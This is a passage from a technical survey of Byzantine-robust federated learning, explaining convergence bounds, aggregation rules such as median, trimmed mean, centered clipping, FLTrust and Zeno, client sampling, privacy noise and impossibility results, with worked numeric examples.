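If n = 20, B² = 4, and the server's rule has the best possible coefficient, κ = f/(n − 2f), the floor simplifies to f·G²/(n − (2 + B²)·f) = f·G²/(20 − 6f).

| Byzantine clients | κ | κB² | Error floor | Rounds needed, relative to no attackers | Error floor if B were 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.056 | 0.22 | 0.07 G² | 1.3 | 0.06 G² |
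| 2 | 0.125 | 0.50 | 0.25 G² | 2 | 0.13 G² |
| 3 | 0.214 | 0.86 | 1.5 G² | 7 | 0.21 G² |
| 4 | 0.333 | 1.33 | no guarantee | – | 0.33 G² |

Going from two Byzantine clients to three multiplies the error floor by six, and with four the guarantee no longer holds. With B = 0, the floor would rise gradually and the guarantee would hold for up to nine Byzantine clients. The guarantee fails when f/n reaches 1/(2 + B²), which is one sixth here, and no algorithm can raise that limit. If B² were 19, the limit would be one client in 21, so a federation of 20 could not tolerate even one Byzantine client.

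Overestimating f also weakens the guarantee. If two clients are Byzantine but the operator configures the rule for three, the guarantee for three applies, so the floor is 1.5 G² instead of 0.25 G².

### The coefficients of real rules

Allouah and colleagues knew of no rule with a coefficient of exactly f/(n − 2f). The proven coefficient of the coordinate-wise median is 4·(1 + f/(n − 2f))², which is above 4 even if only one client in a million is Byzantine. Part of this coefficient is unavoidable for the median. If just over half of the honest clients send 0 and the others send 10, the median is 0, the average is about 5, and the squared error is about as large as the spread. Krum and the geometric median have the same weakness.

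The trimmed mean does better, with 6·f/(n − 2f)·(1 + f/(n − 2f)). This falls towards zero along with the share of Byzantine clients, because a server that trims few values keeps nearly everyone's data. The factor of 6 raises the floor and also limits when the guarantee applies, because κB² must stay below 1. With B² = 4, the trimmed mean has a guarantee against one Byzantine client only if there are at least 27 clients.

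None of these coefficients depends on the number of parameters d, unlike the bounds for identically distributed data. If a rule treats each parameter separately and its squared error in each is at most κ times the spread in that parameter, summing over the parameters gives the same κ for the whole vector. The error bound still normally grows with d, because the spread does.

### Lowering the spread before aggregation

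An aggregation rule's error is proportional to the spread of its inputs, so the server can improve a mediocre rule by first making the inputs more alike. But this also mixes Byzantine updates into more of the inputs.

In nearest-neighbour mixing, from *Fixing by Mixing*, the server replaces each client's vector with the average of the n − f vectors closest to it, including itself, and then applies an ordinary aggregation rule. With the updates 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10 and f = 1, each zero becomes the average of 0, 0, 0 and 10, which is 2.5, and each ten becomes the average of 10, 10, 0 and 0, which is 5. If all five clients are honest, their variance falls from 24 to 1.5, while their average moves only from 4 to 3.5. The median rises from 0 to 2.5, so the two clients with the rarer data have some influence on the result.

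Mixing limits attackers because honest vectors alone can fill an honest client's neighbourhood. There are n − f of them, counting the client's own, so a Byzantine vector can enter only by displacing an honest vector that is at least as far away. In the earlier example with 2, 3, 4, 6 and −30, each honest client's four nearest vectors are the four honest ones. All four honest clients therefore have a mixed value of 3.75, the honest average, and the median returns it.

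Allouah and colleagues proved that mixing turns a rule with coefficient κ into one with a coefficient of at most

(8f/(n − f))·(κ + 1)

Mixing adds the factor f/(n − f), which the median lacked. Combined with any rule whose κ stays bounded, it gives the best possible order of error, (f/n)G², in every run and without randomness. The table gives the proven coefficients, with r = f/(n − 2f).

| Rule | Coefficient | 2 Byzantine of 20 | 2 of 100 | 2 of 100, after mixing |
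|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 6(1 + r) | 6.75 | 6.13 | 1.16 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 4(1 + r)² | 5.06 | 4.17 | 0.84 |
| Geometric median | 4(1 + r)² | 5.06 | 4.17 | 0.84 |
| Trimmed mean | 6r(1 + r) | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Lower limit for any rule | r | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

According to these formulas, mixing makes the trimmed mean slightly worse. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) gives f/n < κ/(8 + 9κ) as the general condition for an improvement, so in theory mixing never helps once a ninth of the clients are Byzantine. In Allouah and colleagues' own experiments, however, mixing made the trimmed mean considerably more accurate. They suspected that a worst-case coefficient cannot capture this benefit but that an average-case analysis might.

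The server compares every pair of vectors, as it does for Krum. This takes about n²·d operations per round, or 2 billion for n = 100 clients and d = 200,000 parameters, which is far fewer than a spectral filter needs.

Bucketing is older and simpler. In each round, the server shuffles the clients, divides them into buckets of s, averages within each bucket and feeds the averages to a robust rule. This resembles the group averages of Chen and colleagues, but the groups are random and serve a different purpose. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, proved that bucketing divides the expected squared distance between honest inputs by s. However, the share of contaminated inputs can rise by a factor of s, because one Byzantine client can corrupt its whole bucket's average. A median that tolerates just under half of its inputs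 being bad therefore tolerates just under a quarter of the clients being bad when s is 2.

With s = 2, the values 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10 can be split into two pairs and a single in 15 ways. The median of the bucket averages is 5 in 12 of them and 0 in the other three. The expected output is therefore 4, the mean of the five values, although the server never returns 4 in any round. Bucketing's guarantee holds only on average over the shuffles, and the randomness remains even if every client computes an exact gradient, which is why Allouah and colleagues prefer mixing.

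### Centered clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues also have a rule of their own, centered clipping, which relies on a guess instead of comparisons between clients. It comes from Karimireddy and colleagues' *Learning from History*, and it works as follows:

1. The server starts from a guess v, normally the combined update of the previous round.
2. It subtracts v from each client's update.
3. If a difference is longer than a radius τ, the server shortens it to length τ and keeps its direction.
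4. It averages the differences and adds the result to v. It may repeat the procedure from the new v, but one pass is often enough.

For the updates 2, 3, 4, 6 and −30, a guess of 3 and a radius of 3, the differences are −1, 0, 1, 3 and −33. The server shortens the last one to −3, so the five sum to zero and the output stays at 3. It would also be 3 if the Byzantine client sent −3,000. The server keeps every client's update, but each can shift the output from the guess by at most τ/n, where τ is the radius and n is the number of clients. With updates of 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10, a guess of 0 and a radius of 10, no difference exceeds the radius, and the output is the exact average, 4.

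The 2021 proof covered at most 10% Byzantine clients and contained a constant of 4,000, which Karimireddy and colleagues had not tried to optimize. The 2026 paper on the truncated-quadratic loss extended the guarantee to any fraction δ = f/n below one half, with

κ = 4δ/(1 − 2√(δ(1 − δ)))

This is 1.0 for two Byzantine clients of 20 and 0.11 for two of 100, close to the trimmed mean. But it holds only for one particular radius:

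τ² = ((1 − δ)/δ)·(‖v − x̄‖² + spread of the honest updates)

The server has access to neither the honest average x̄ nor the honest spread. It also can't simply fix a radius τ. When the honest updates are all equal, a κ-robust rule must return exactly that value, but clipping with a fixed τ lets the Byzantine clients shift the output by up to δτ. Karimireddy and colleagues called designing a clipping rule that adapts its own radius an important open question.

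The same paper shows that clipping stays biased even with the ideal radius. With 20 clients, two of them Byzantine, an honest spread of 1, and a guess that already equals the honest average, the formula gives a radius of 3. If both Byzantine clients send huge values in the same direction, each contributes a difference shortened to 3, and the output moves away from the correct value by 2 × 3/20 = 0.3. The paper proposes ignoring any update outside the radius instead of shortening it, which leaves the guess unchanged in this example. This stops an attacker who sends huge values, but one who knows the radius can send a value just inside it and still move the output by almost 0.3 on the first pass.

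### Client momentum

The bounds so far all assume exact gradients. If clients compute their gradients on random batches, the honest updates also differ because of noise, and their expected spread can reach G² + B²·‖g‖² + σ². The rule multiplies this spread by κ, so the error floor becomes about κ(G² + σ²)/(1 − κB²). The term proportional to κσ² remains even if every client has the same data.

Client momentum removes the noise term. Each client keeps a running average m of its own gradients and sends that instead of the latest gradient:

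new m = β·(old m) + (1 − β)·(latest gradient)

With β = 0.9, the average effectively covers about the last ten gradients. The noise in different rounds is independent, so much of it cancels, and its variance falls by a factor of (1 + β)/(1 − β), which is 19. With β = 0.99, the factor is 199. Averaging makes a Byzantine client easier to notice when it hides a small, consistent push in the noise, which is why Karimireddy and colleagues proposed momentum as a defence.

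A larger β gives more weight to old gradients, which are slightly out of date because they were computed at earlier parameters. The resulting error is small only if the model has moved little since then, so the proofs tie β to the step size. For longer training runs, the steps are smaller and β is closer to 1. Ruan and colleagues set β = 1 − 32γL for a step size γ proportional to 1/√T. At the largest step their theorem allows, β equals 1 − 1/√T, which is 0.9 for a run of 100 rounds and 0.99 for 10,000. The remaining noise variance is then proportional to σ²/√T, so its contribution to the error shrinks as T grows instead of remaining in the floor.

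For identically distributed data this removes the floor entirely. In *Learning from History*, Karimireddy and colleagues proved that the average squared gradient is at most of order

√((σ²/T)·(1/n + δ))

which goes to zero, although more slowly than without attackers. Recruiting clients does little to speed it up. If 10% of clients are Byzantine, going from 20 clients to 2,000 reduces the sum 1/n + δ from 0.15 to 0.1005, and the bound by only 18%. A variant with a correction for the out-of-date gradients improves the dependence on rounds from T^(−1/2) to T^(−2/3). Halving the bound then takes about 2.8 times as many rounds instead of four times.

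Momentum does not reduce heterogeneity. If one client's exact gradient is 0 and another's is 10 in every round, their running averages approach 0 and 10. The server still receives conflicting updates from two groups of honest clients, and an attacker can still hide between them. Accordingly, when Karimireddy and colleagues combined momentum with bucketing for clients with different data, the error floor no longer depended on noise but still included a term of order δG².

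They could remove that term only by assuming G = 0, which means that the honest clients share a best model and the spread is at most B²·‖g‖². The honest updates then become more similar as training approaches a stationary point, so attackers can distort the aggregate less and less. Karimireddy and colleagues argued that this assumption holds for most realistic tasks, because large networks can fit every training example. That is a strong claim for a federation, because two honest hospitals may label identical scans differently, and no model can fit both sets of labels.

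### The unified analysis of 2026

By 2025 the proofs covered random batches with a fixed limit G², or (G, B)-dissimilarity with exact gradients, but not random batches with (G, B)-dissimilarity for general κ-robust rules. Ruan and colleagues proved that case in April 2026. It was difficult because under (G, B)-dissimilarity the spread between clients depends on the current gradient, which depends on the noise in all earlier rounds. The effects of different data and batch noise therefore do not separate cleanly.

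The table gives their rates without constants and without the powers of 1 − κB² that divide every term. The rows for smooth losses bound the squared gradient, averaged over the rounds. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) rows bound the gap between the last model's loss and the lowest possible loss, and omit a term that falls exponentially.

| Loss | Client momentum | Term that shrinks | Error floor |
|---|---|---|---|
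| Smooth | No | (D + σ²)/√T | κG² + κσ² |
| Smooth | Yes | (D + (1 + κ)σ²)/√T | κG² |
| Smooth and PL | No | ((1 + κ)σ² + κG²)/T | (κG² + κσ²)/μ |
| Smooth and PL | Yes | (1 + κ)σ²/T | κG²/μ |

Momentum lowers the floor but does not change the power of T. In the example with 20 clients and f = 2, if G² is 1 and σ² is 10, the floor is 2.75 without momentum and 0.25 with it, ignoring constants. If the batches are large enough to make σ² small compared with G², momentum barely helps. Ruan and colleagues also proved that both floors are the best possible for these two algorithms when only the rule's κ is known.

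Their theorem for training without momentum allows a step of at most a/L, where a is below 1/4, only if κB² is less than (1 − 4a)/(1 + 2a). In the example with 20 clients, the step must be below 1/(10L) with two Byzantine clients and below 1/(40L) with three, whereas exact gradients allow 1/L in both cases. The theorem with momentum requires steps of at most 1/(32L) and κB² to be below a constant that its statement does not specify.

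The same bounds apply when nobody attacks, if κ stands for the rule's error when all inputs are honest. That error is normally not zero. For example, the median of 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10 is 0, while their mean is 4. The defence may therefore make the model worse in every run, including those without an attack.

### What the proofs still assume

(G, B)-dissimilarity is more realistic than a fixed bound G², but it must still hold for every setting of the parameters, and no operator can check it without seeing the clients' data. It fails if the honest gradients can cancel out while being arbitrarily long. Ruan and colleagues list a weaker condition as future work.

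They also want to relax the limit σ² on the noise, which has the same defect as G². Suppose one client holds both examples from the two-client regression problem and picks one at random in each round. Its gradient is then θ or 0 with equal probability, so the variance is θ²/4, which exceeds any fixed σ² when |θ| is large enough.

Smoothness holds only approximately for the many networks with units whose gradient jumps at a kink. Even where it holds, the theorems' step sizes depend on L, which nobody knows for a large network. In practice, people tune the step size by trial and error.

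Trimming, Krum's score and nearest-neighbour mixing all use f directly. If more than f clients are Byzantine, the guarantees no longer hold, and the operator gets no warning. The truncated-quadratic rule, by contrast, remains robust if the server always assumes that about half of the clients are Byzantine, but this assumption leads to a larger error.

Finally, the Byzantine clients must stay the same throughout training. Momentum works because the server judges each client partly by its past gradients, which doesn't help against an attacker who controls different clients in each round. Karimireddy and colleagues showed that no algorithm can then converge to the optimum if gradients are noisy. They suggested registering all participants in advance, perhaps with identification. Even with registration, a phone that takes part in one round and is then absent for a month has no recent gradients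 to average.

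## Proofs with client sampling, local training or trusted server data

A real server contacts only a cohort of clients in each round. The guarantees so far require that Byzantine clients send only a minority of the updates that the server combines. A random cohort can violate this condition even if few clients in the whole population are Byzantine.

### Byzantine majorities in small cohorts

If 20% of a large population is Byzantine and the server draws a cohort of 10 at random each round, the probability that at least five are Byzantine is 3.3%, so a run of 500 rounds contains about 16 such rounds on average. One can be enough to ruin the model, because attackers who make up half of a cohort can move its median as far as they like. With cohorts of 50, the probability that at least 25 clients are Byzantine is about two in a million, and the chance of any such round in a run of 500 is about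 one in a thousand.

A larger cohort helps only if the operator sets the rule to tolerate a larger share of Byzantine clients than the population contains. If 20% of the population is Byzantine and the rule tolerates exactly that share, 32% of 10-client cohorts exceed the limit, compared with 42% of 50-client cohorts.

Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, worked out how large the cohort and the margin must be. They analysed FedRo, which is federated averaging with a κ-robust rule in place of the average. An earlier analysis by Data and Diggavi had assumed that Byzantine clients make up less than a third of every cohort. FedRo needs only a limit on the Byzantine share a of the whole population, plus uniform random sampling. If the operator wants a probability p that no cohort in T rounds breaks the rule's limit, a cohort of

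2·ln(4T/(1 − p)) / ln(1/(4a(1 − a))) + 2

clients is enough, after rounding the fraction up. For 500 rounds and p = 0.99, that is 26 clients if 10% of the population is Byzantine, 57 if 20% is, and 601 if 40% is. The population size does not appear, so 57 clients are enough for a federation of a thousand or a million.

The formula gives a larger cohort than necessary, since an exact calculation for 20% Byzantine clients gives about 40. Allouah and colleagues also proved that a cohort smaller than the formula's by more than a constant factor is unsafe. When they trained an image classifier with 150 clients, 30 of them Byzantine, training failed with cohorts of fewer than 30.

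The operator must then choose f_c, the number of Byzantine clients that the rule tolerates in a cohort of c. Allouah and colleagues take the smallest f_c for which x = f_c/c satisfies

c·[x·ln(x/a) + (1 − x)·ln((1 − x)/(1 − a))] ≥ ln(T/(1 − p))

The table applies this to a Byzantine share of 20%, with 500 rounds and p = 0.99. Its last column gives f_c/(c − 2f_c), the lowest coefficient any rule can have.

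| Cohort | Byzantine clients to tolerate | Share of cohort | Lower limit on κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 28 | 49% | 28 |
| 100 | 41 | 41% | 2.3 |
| 186 | 65 | 35% | 1.2 |
| 500 | 144 | 29% | 0.68 |
| Everyone | 20% of clients | 20% | 0.33 |

The smallest permitted cohort therefore has a very large error floor. Above a second threshold, 186 clients in this example, the floor is within a constant factor of the best possible. Allouah and colleagues describe this as diminishing returns, because larger cohorts can then improve the floor by at most that factor, which is still about 3.5 according to the table.

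### The FedRo bound

Each sampled honest client takes K steps on its own data and uploads the total change in its model. The theorem assumes the fixed limits G² on heterogeneity and σ² on gradient noise. With small enough steps, and with probability at least p,

average over the rounds of ‖gradient of the honest loss‖² ≤ (terms that shrink as T grows) + 165κ(σ²/K + 6G²)

Here κ is the coefficient for f_c Byzantine clients in a cohort of c. The constants are much larger than in the earlier bounds. With κ = 0.1 and G² = 1, the simplest bound for exact gradients had a floor of 0.4, while this one has a floor of 99 without counting noise.

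The probability p covers the draw of the cohorts, and the average on the left is an expected value over runs in which no cohort exceeds f_c. With p = 0.99, the theorem gives no guarantee for up to 1% of runs. Cutting this risk to 0.01% raises the smallest cohort in the example only from 57 to 78. Training for 50,000 rounds instead of 500, with the risk kept at 1%, has the same effect.

Local steps reduce the noise term because a client's total change is roughly the sum of K noisy gradients, whose errors partly cancel, as they would with a batch K times larger. More steps also make the client's model drift towards its own data, so the theorem requires a local step size of at most 1/(16LK). With this limit, the drift adds only terms that disappear as T grows, whereas the floor in Data and Diggavi's analysis rose in proportion to K. Local steps don't change the 6G² term.

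Client momentum removed σ² from the error floor when every client took part in every round, but it needs recent gradients from the same client. If a server draws 100 phones per round from a million, at least 95% of the phones are never drawn in 500 rounds. Allouah and colleagues therefore left open whether any method could remove the κσ² term when the server samples clients.

In *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2025) have the server store every client's latest momentum. In each round, the server replaces the stored vectors of the sampled clients, shrinks the others slightly, and applies the robust rule to all n stored vectors. Byzantine clients can then fill a cohort without becoming a majority of the rule's inputs. The error floor is proportional to κG² at any participation rate and has no noise term.

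Every client must take part in the first round, and the server must store one full vector per client, which takes 800 gigabytes for a million clients and 200,000 parameters. The theorem also limits the share of Byzantine clients. In the simple case without gradient noise that Otsuka and colleagues work through, the limit is about 0.2% at 10% participation. They call this condition mild because the limit does not shrink to zero as participation falls. In their tests with 20% Byzantine clients, the method mostly trained well, but the theorem does not explain why.

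Malinovsky and colleagues handle Byzantine majorities in another way, by clipping the change in each client's gradient since the previous round. Their analysis relies on occasional rounds in which every client takes part, and Allouah and colleagues point out that its floor is inversely proportional to how often those rounds occur.

All these results depend on the server choosing clients at random. According to *Convergence of Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2025), real availability depends on battery level, usage and network conditions, often in ways that the server does not know. Attackers can also make themselves more available than honest users. A formula in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (Maric and Abbas, 2026) implies that if a fifth of all clients are Byzantine and they take part four times as often as the rest, they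 make up half of the average cohort, so no cohort size is large enough to ensure an honest majority.

### Scoring updates with clean data

A server with some trustworthy data can test which of two equal groups of clients is honest, so some methods no longer require that fewer than half of the clients be Byzantine and instead make an assumption about the data.

FLTrust, by Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), uses a small clean "root" dataset, often of only 100 examples. In each round:

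1. The server trains on the root data and obtains its own update.
2. It gives each client a trust score, the cosine of the angle between the client's update and its own. Negative scores become zero.
3. It rescales every client's update to the length of its own.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by the trust scores.

If the server's update is (1, 0) and two honest clients send (2, 0) and (3, 4), their scores are 1 and 0.6 and their rescaled updates are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The weighted average is (0.85, 0.3). A Byzantine client that sends (−100, 0) gets a score of 0, so it has no effect.

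The convergence theorem covers any number of Byzantine clients, but it assumes a strongly convex loss, thin tails, one local step, and root and client data all drawn from the same distribution. The remaining distance to the best model is proportional to √(d/|D₀|), where d is the number of parameters and |D₀| is the number of root examples. With 200,000 parameters and 100 root examples, that factor is about 45.

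The theorem has a more basic problem, however. Its bound multiplies the initial distance in every round by

√(1 − μ²/(4L²)) + 2αL + (a positive term that depends on the root data)

where μ is the strong-convexity constant and α the step size. The proof sets α to μ/(2L²), which makes the second term μ/L. If μ/L is 0.1, the first two terms add up to 1.099, so after 100 rounds the bound is at least 12,000 times the initial distance. Cao and colleagues claim convergence only if the factor is below 1, but the first two terms alone exceed 1 for every positive step size. The reason is that the proof allows the combined update to differ from the true gradient by twice the gradient's length, and a descent argument needs an error shorter than the gradient. An attacker can exploit this by sending updates at just under 90 degrees to the server's, which still get a positive score.

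So the case for FLTrust is empirical. In one experiment by Cao and colleagues, 60% of the clients ran an attack designed for FLTrust, and the digit classifier still had a 4% error rate, the same as plain averaging without an attack.

Zeno, by Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), tests each update directly. The server measures how much a step along update u would lower the loss on a few of its own examples, then subtracts a penalty for size:

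score = (loss before the step) − (loss after the step) − ρ‖u‖²

Suppose the loss is θ²/2, the model is at θ = 2, the step size is 0.5 and ρ is 0.1. The honest gradient of 2 scores 1.1, the reversed gradient of −2 scores −2.9, and an oversized update of 6 scores −2.1. The server discards the b lowest-scoring updates and averages the rest. It draws the examples it uses for scoring only after the updates arrive, so attackers cannot tailor their updates to those examples.

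The theorem needs only one honest client, and the Byzantine clients may change from round to round. It allows non-convex losses but limits both the noise variance σ² and the average squared length of honest gradients. For identically distributed data the error floor is

2(b − f + 1)(n − f)σ²/(n − b)²

With 20 clients, eight of them Byzantine, the floor is 0.17σ² if the server discards exactly eight updates and 1.9σ² if it discards 12, so a good estimate of f still helps the operator.

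A second result covers clients with different data, but it assumes that the server's loss is an unbiased estimate of the average loss over all clients. Xie and colleagues have in mind a server that holds the whole dataset and hands out parts of it, as in volunteer computing, whereas federated learning is meant for cases where the server cannot do this.

### When the server's data is unrepresentative

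Suppose the honest loss is lowest at θ = 4 but the loss on the server's data is lowest at θ = 3. Under FLTrust, a model that starts at 0 moves towards 3, where the server's update shrinks to zero. FLTrust rescales every client's update to the length of the server's, so training stops there whatever the clients send. Under Zeno, a step from 3 towards 4 raises the server's loss and gets a negative score, while an attacker who sends a zero update scores zero. Both methods can therefore reject honest clients whose data contain information that the server's data lack.

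*Secure Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning via Clustering* (Velicheti, Xia and Koyejo, 2021) proves a bound for Zeno++, a later variant of Zeno, with several local steps per client. It replaces the assumption of unbiased data with a limit V₁ on the squared distance between the gradient on the server's data and the true gradient. For a fixed step size, V₁ adds directly to the error floor.

*Federated Art Chase* (2026) uses FLTrust in a setting where root data is easy to get. The provider has already trained the model on its own clean images and keeps 1,000 of them for scoring. These images cover the categories the provider knew about, but the clients' data may differ from the provider's, which is a common reason for training on client data.

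In *Bant* (2025), the server goes beyond scoring clients one by one and looks for the weighting of their updates that gives the lowest loss on a trial function. A version of the method handles partial participation.

### Limiting influence through the loss

RSA, by Li, Xu and colleagues (2018), needs no server data. Every client keeps its own model, and the training objective includes a penalty of λ times the distance between that model and the server's. With the most common version of the penalty, each client can push each of the server's parameters up or down by at most the step size times λ per round. If a server parameter is at 3, a Byzantine client that sends −30 for it has the same influence as one that sends 2.9.

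If the earlier values 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10 are the best models of five honest clients, each with the loss (θ − its value)²/2, the right answer is 4, but Krum and the median returned 0. Under RSA, the server's model settles at 0.67 when λ is 1 and at 2 when λ is 3. When λ is 6 or more, it settles at 4 and all the clients' models match it.

Li and colleagues' first theorem generalises this threshold. The penalised problem has the same solution as the original one if λ is at least the largest absolute value of any entry in any honest client's gradient at the best model. In the example, those gradients are 4 and −6, so the threshold is 6.

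A larger λ also gives attackers more power. If a sixth client is Byzantine and always pushes downwards, the result falls from 4 to 2 when λ is 6, and to −8 when λ is 60. For strongly convex losses, the method is therefore guaranteed to converge to within a squared distance of order λ²f² of the best model.

RSA replaces the assumption of identical data with a condition on the clients' gradients at a single point, the best model. The more the clients' data differs, the larger λ must be, which raises the error floor. Since the server does not know those gradients, it has to tune λ by trial. Li and colleagues recommend a value somewhat below the threshold, which leaves a small permanent error but reduces exposure to attackers.

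### Noise added for privacy

Individual updates can reveal a client's data. Differential privacy limits this by requiring that a change to one training example multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. In the local version, each client clips its update to a maximum length τ and adds random noise before sending it. Each round reveals more about the data, so the noise must grow with the square root of the number of rounds to keep ε fixed.

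This noise makes honest updates harder to distinguish from hostile ones. If it has variance v in each of d parameters, it leaves a squared error of d·v/(n − f) in the average of n − f honest updates. It also raises the spread of the updates by about d·v, so a robust rule can add an error of κ·d·v. With 100 clients, 10 of them Byzantine, and the lowest possible κ of 0.125, the second error can be 11 times the first. With 10,000 clients and the same Byzantine share, it can be more than 1,000 times the first, because extra clients average out the noise without lowering κ.

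Earlier proofs that combined privacy with robustness usually assumed a fixed limit on the length of every gradient, an assumption that fails even for a quadratic loss. In March 2026, Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues dropped this assumption in *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions*. Their clients clip the difference between their momentum and a running record of what they have already sent, so clipping distorts less as the record approaches the momentum. The proof assumes smooth losses and thin-tailed gradient noise. It bounds heterogeneity only at the starting model, where a finite bound always exists.

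With high probability, and without constants, logarithms and terms that shrink with T, the average squared gradient is at most

Δ₀·(R + R^(2/3)), where R = √d/(ε√(n − f)) + √κ·√d/ε + √κ

The first term of R comes from privacy alone, the second from privacy and Byzantine clients together, and the third from Byzantine clients alone. With 200,000 parameters, ε = 8, 100 clients, 10 of them Byzantine, and κ = 0.125, the three terms are 5.9, 19.8 and 0.35.

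Δ₀ is at least L times the gap between the initial loss and the lowest possible loss. Smoothness alone limits the starting model's squared gradient to twice that product, so the bound shows progress only if R is below 1. Islamov and colleagues derived this rate for cases in which the first term is at least 1, so the bound never meets that condition. The result shows how the two kinds of error multiply, but not that a private and robust model improves during training.

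Without privacy noise, the weaker heterogeneity assumption also makes the floor depend on how bad the starting model was, because R is then √κ and the floor is proportional to Δ₀·(√κ + κ^(1/3)). Islamov and colleagues proved a separate theorem for that case, using the fixed limit G² at all parameter values again, and recovered the usual floor, proportional to κG².

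## Impossibility results: errors no defence can avoid

Nearly all the guarantees so far contain an error floor, which could come from a loose proof, a poor aggregation rule or the problem itself. Lower bounds help to separate these causes. A lower bound is a proof that, for every method of a certain kind, there is some federation on which the method's error is at least a given amount. The method may still do much better on most federations.

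### Two federations that look the same

Suppose ten clients train a model with one parameter θ, and f is 2. Each client's loss is half the squared distance between θ and the value that best fits its data. That value is 1 for clients 1 and 2, and 0 for the other eight. All ten compute exact gradients and follow the protocol.

If clients 9 and 10 are Byzantine, clients 1 to 8 are honest and the honest loss is lowest at 2/8 = 0.25. But clients 1 and 2 could instead be Byzantine and only pretending to hold data that favours 1. Clients 3 to 10 would then be honest, and the honest loss would be lowest at 0.

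The server receives the same messages in both cases, in every round and for every θ it sends out, so it ends with the same model. The honest optimum is 0 in one case and 0.25 in the other, so the model is at least 0.125 from the optimum in at least one of them. In that case, the honest loss is at least 0.125²/2, or about 0.0078, above its minimum. Running more rounds or keeping a record of past rounds doesn't help, because the record is the same in both cases. If the server picks its answer at random, its expected excess loss is still at least 0.0078 in one of the cases.

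If clients 9 and 10 in this example are Byzantine, they behave exactly like honest clients with ordinary data, and the only difference is that the honest loss excludes their data. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) explains that such errors arise in general because a server cannot distinguish Byzantine clients from honest clients with outlying losses.

Any rule with a finite robustness coefficient κ has a worst-case error of 0.25 here, twice the unavoidable 0.125. Such a rule must return the common value whenever n − f updates agree. In every round, clients 1 and 2 send θ − 1 and the other eight send θ, so the rule returns θ and training ends at 0. If clients 1 and 2 are honest, the optimum is 0.25, and the excess loss is four times the unavoidable amount. Stopping at 0.125 would minimise the worst-case error, but the rule would then err even when the eight clients that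 agree are the honest ones, which the definition of κ forbids.

The same argument explains why f must stay below half of n. In *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022), half of the clients prefer −1, the other half prefer 1, and the server must come within 0.5 of whichever half is honest. No number is within 0.5 of both. If the halves prefer −1,000 and 1,000, the server misses by at least 1,000 for one of the two possible honest halves, although the honest clients all agree. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) applies the argument to federations that also add noise for privacy.

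### The breakdown point

In the ten-client example, clients 3 to 8 are honest in both cases, and their pull towards 0 keeps the two possible optima close together. If their losses were flatter, the pull would be weaker and the optima would be farther apart. Allouah and colleagues used this idea to prove that the breakdown point is 1/(2 + B²), where B is a parameter of the (G, B)-dissimilarity assumption.

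Here is their construction for ten clients, f = 2, G² = 1 and B² = 3:

- Clients 1 and 2 have the loss 2(θ − 10)².
- Clients 3 to 8 have the loss θ²/4,800, which is almost flat.
- Clients 9 and 10 have the loss 2θ².

If clients 9 and 10 are Byzantine, the honest loss is lowest at 9.997, because the six flat losses barely shift the minimum. If clients 1 and 2 are Byzantine, it is lowest at 0. Any answer is wrong by at least about 5 in one of the two cases. Replacing 10 by 100 and 4,800 by 480,000 raises the unavoidable error to about 50, and the honest clients still satisfy the assumption with the same G and B. The error can therefore be made arbitrarily large, so no algorithm can guarantee a bound on it for these values of n, f, G and B.

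The threshold follows from a short calculation. Suppose that the flat losses are so flat that those n − 2f clients send practically zero, while the other f honest clients send a gradient u. The average honest gradient is then g = (f/(n − f))·u, and the spread is

f(n − 2f)/(n − f)² · ‖u‖² = ((n − 2f)/f)·‖g‖²

If only f honest clients hold information about the optimum, f Byzantine clients can contradict them with equal weight. (G, B)-dissimilarity allows this if B² ≥ (n − 2f)/f, which is the same as f/n ≥ 1/(2 + B²). The threshold is one half for B = 0, which is the old limit, and one fifth for B² = 3. Two Byzantine clients out of ten are exactly one fifth.

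Below the threshold, the assumption limits how flat the losses can be. The best choice of flatness then gives a lower bound for every algorithm:

excess honest loss ≥ (1/8μ) · f/(n − (2 + B²)f) · G²

The ten-client example that began this section has μ = 1, B = 0 and G² = 0.1875, and the formula gives 0.0078, which matches the value found by hand.

No method can guarantee a squared gradient below a quarter of f·G²/(n − (2 + B²)f), and the upper bound for a rule with the smallest possible κ is the full expression. With 20 clients and B² = 4, going from two Byzantine clients to three raises the lower bound from 0.0625 G² to 0.375 G² and the upper bound from 0.25 G² to 1.5 G². Since both bounds rise sixfold, the increase comes from the problem itself rather than from the proof of the upper bound.

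Before this result, several researchers had assumed that f/n was at most of order 1/B² to make their proofs work. Allouah and colleagues showed that some such assumption is necessary. They also saw training on handwritten digits fail well before half the clients were Byzantine.

The theorem concerns only guarantees based on G and B. A federation above the threshold may still train well if its clients are very different from the three groups in the construction. The argument also assumes that the server has only the clients' messages, so it does not cover a server with clean data of its own, which could test whether θ = 0 or θ = 10 fits that data better.

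A lower bound also applies only to the quantity it bounds. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) studies a robust version of Muon, a training method that orthogonalises the momentum before each step. The paper's upper bound contains a heterogeneity term that no choice of step size or momentum can remove. This agrees with the known lower bounds, but those are on the expected excess loss, while the new upper bound is on the expected length of the gradient. The paper therefore does not claim that its result is optimal.

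### Rules that ignore who sent what

Errors can persist even if every client has the same data, provided that the gradients are noisy. Karimireddy and colleagues proved this for every permutation-invariant method, which is a method whose result stays the same if somebody shuffles the clients' names separately in each round. Krum, the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median all have this property. For each such method there is a strongly convex problem on which the expected excess loss remains at least of order

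(f/n)·σ²/μ

however long training runs. Larger batches reduce σ² and therefore the bound, but more rounds do not.

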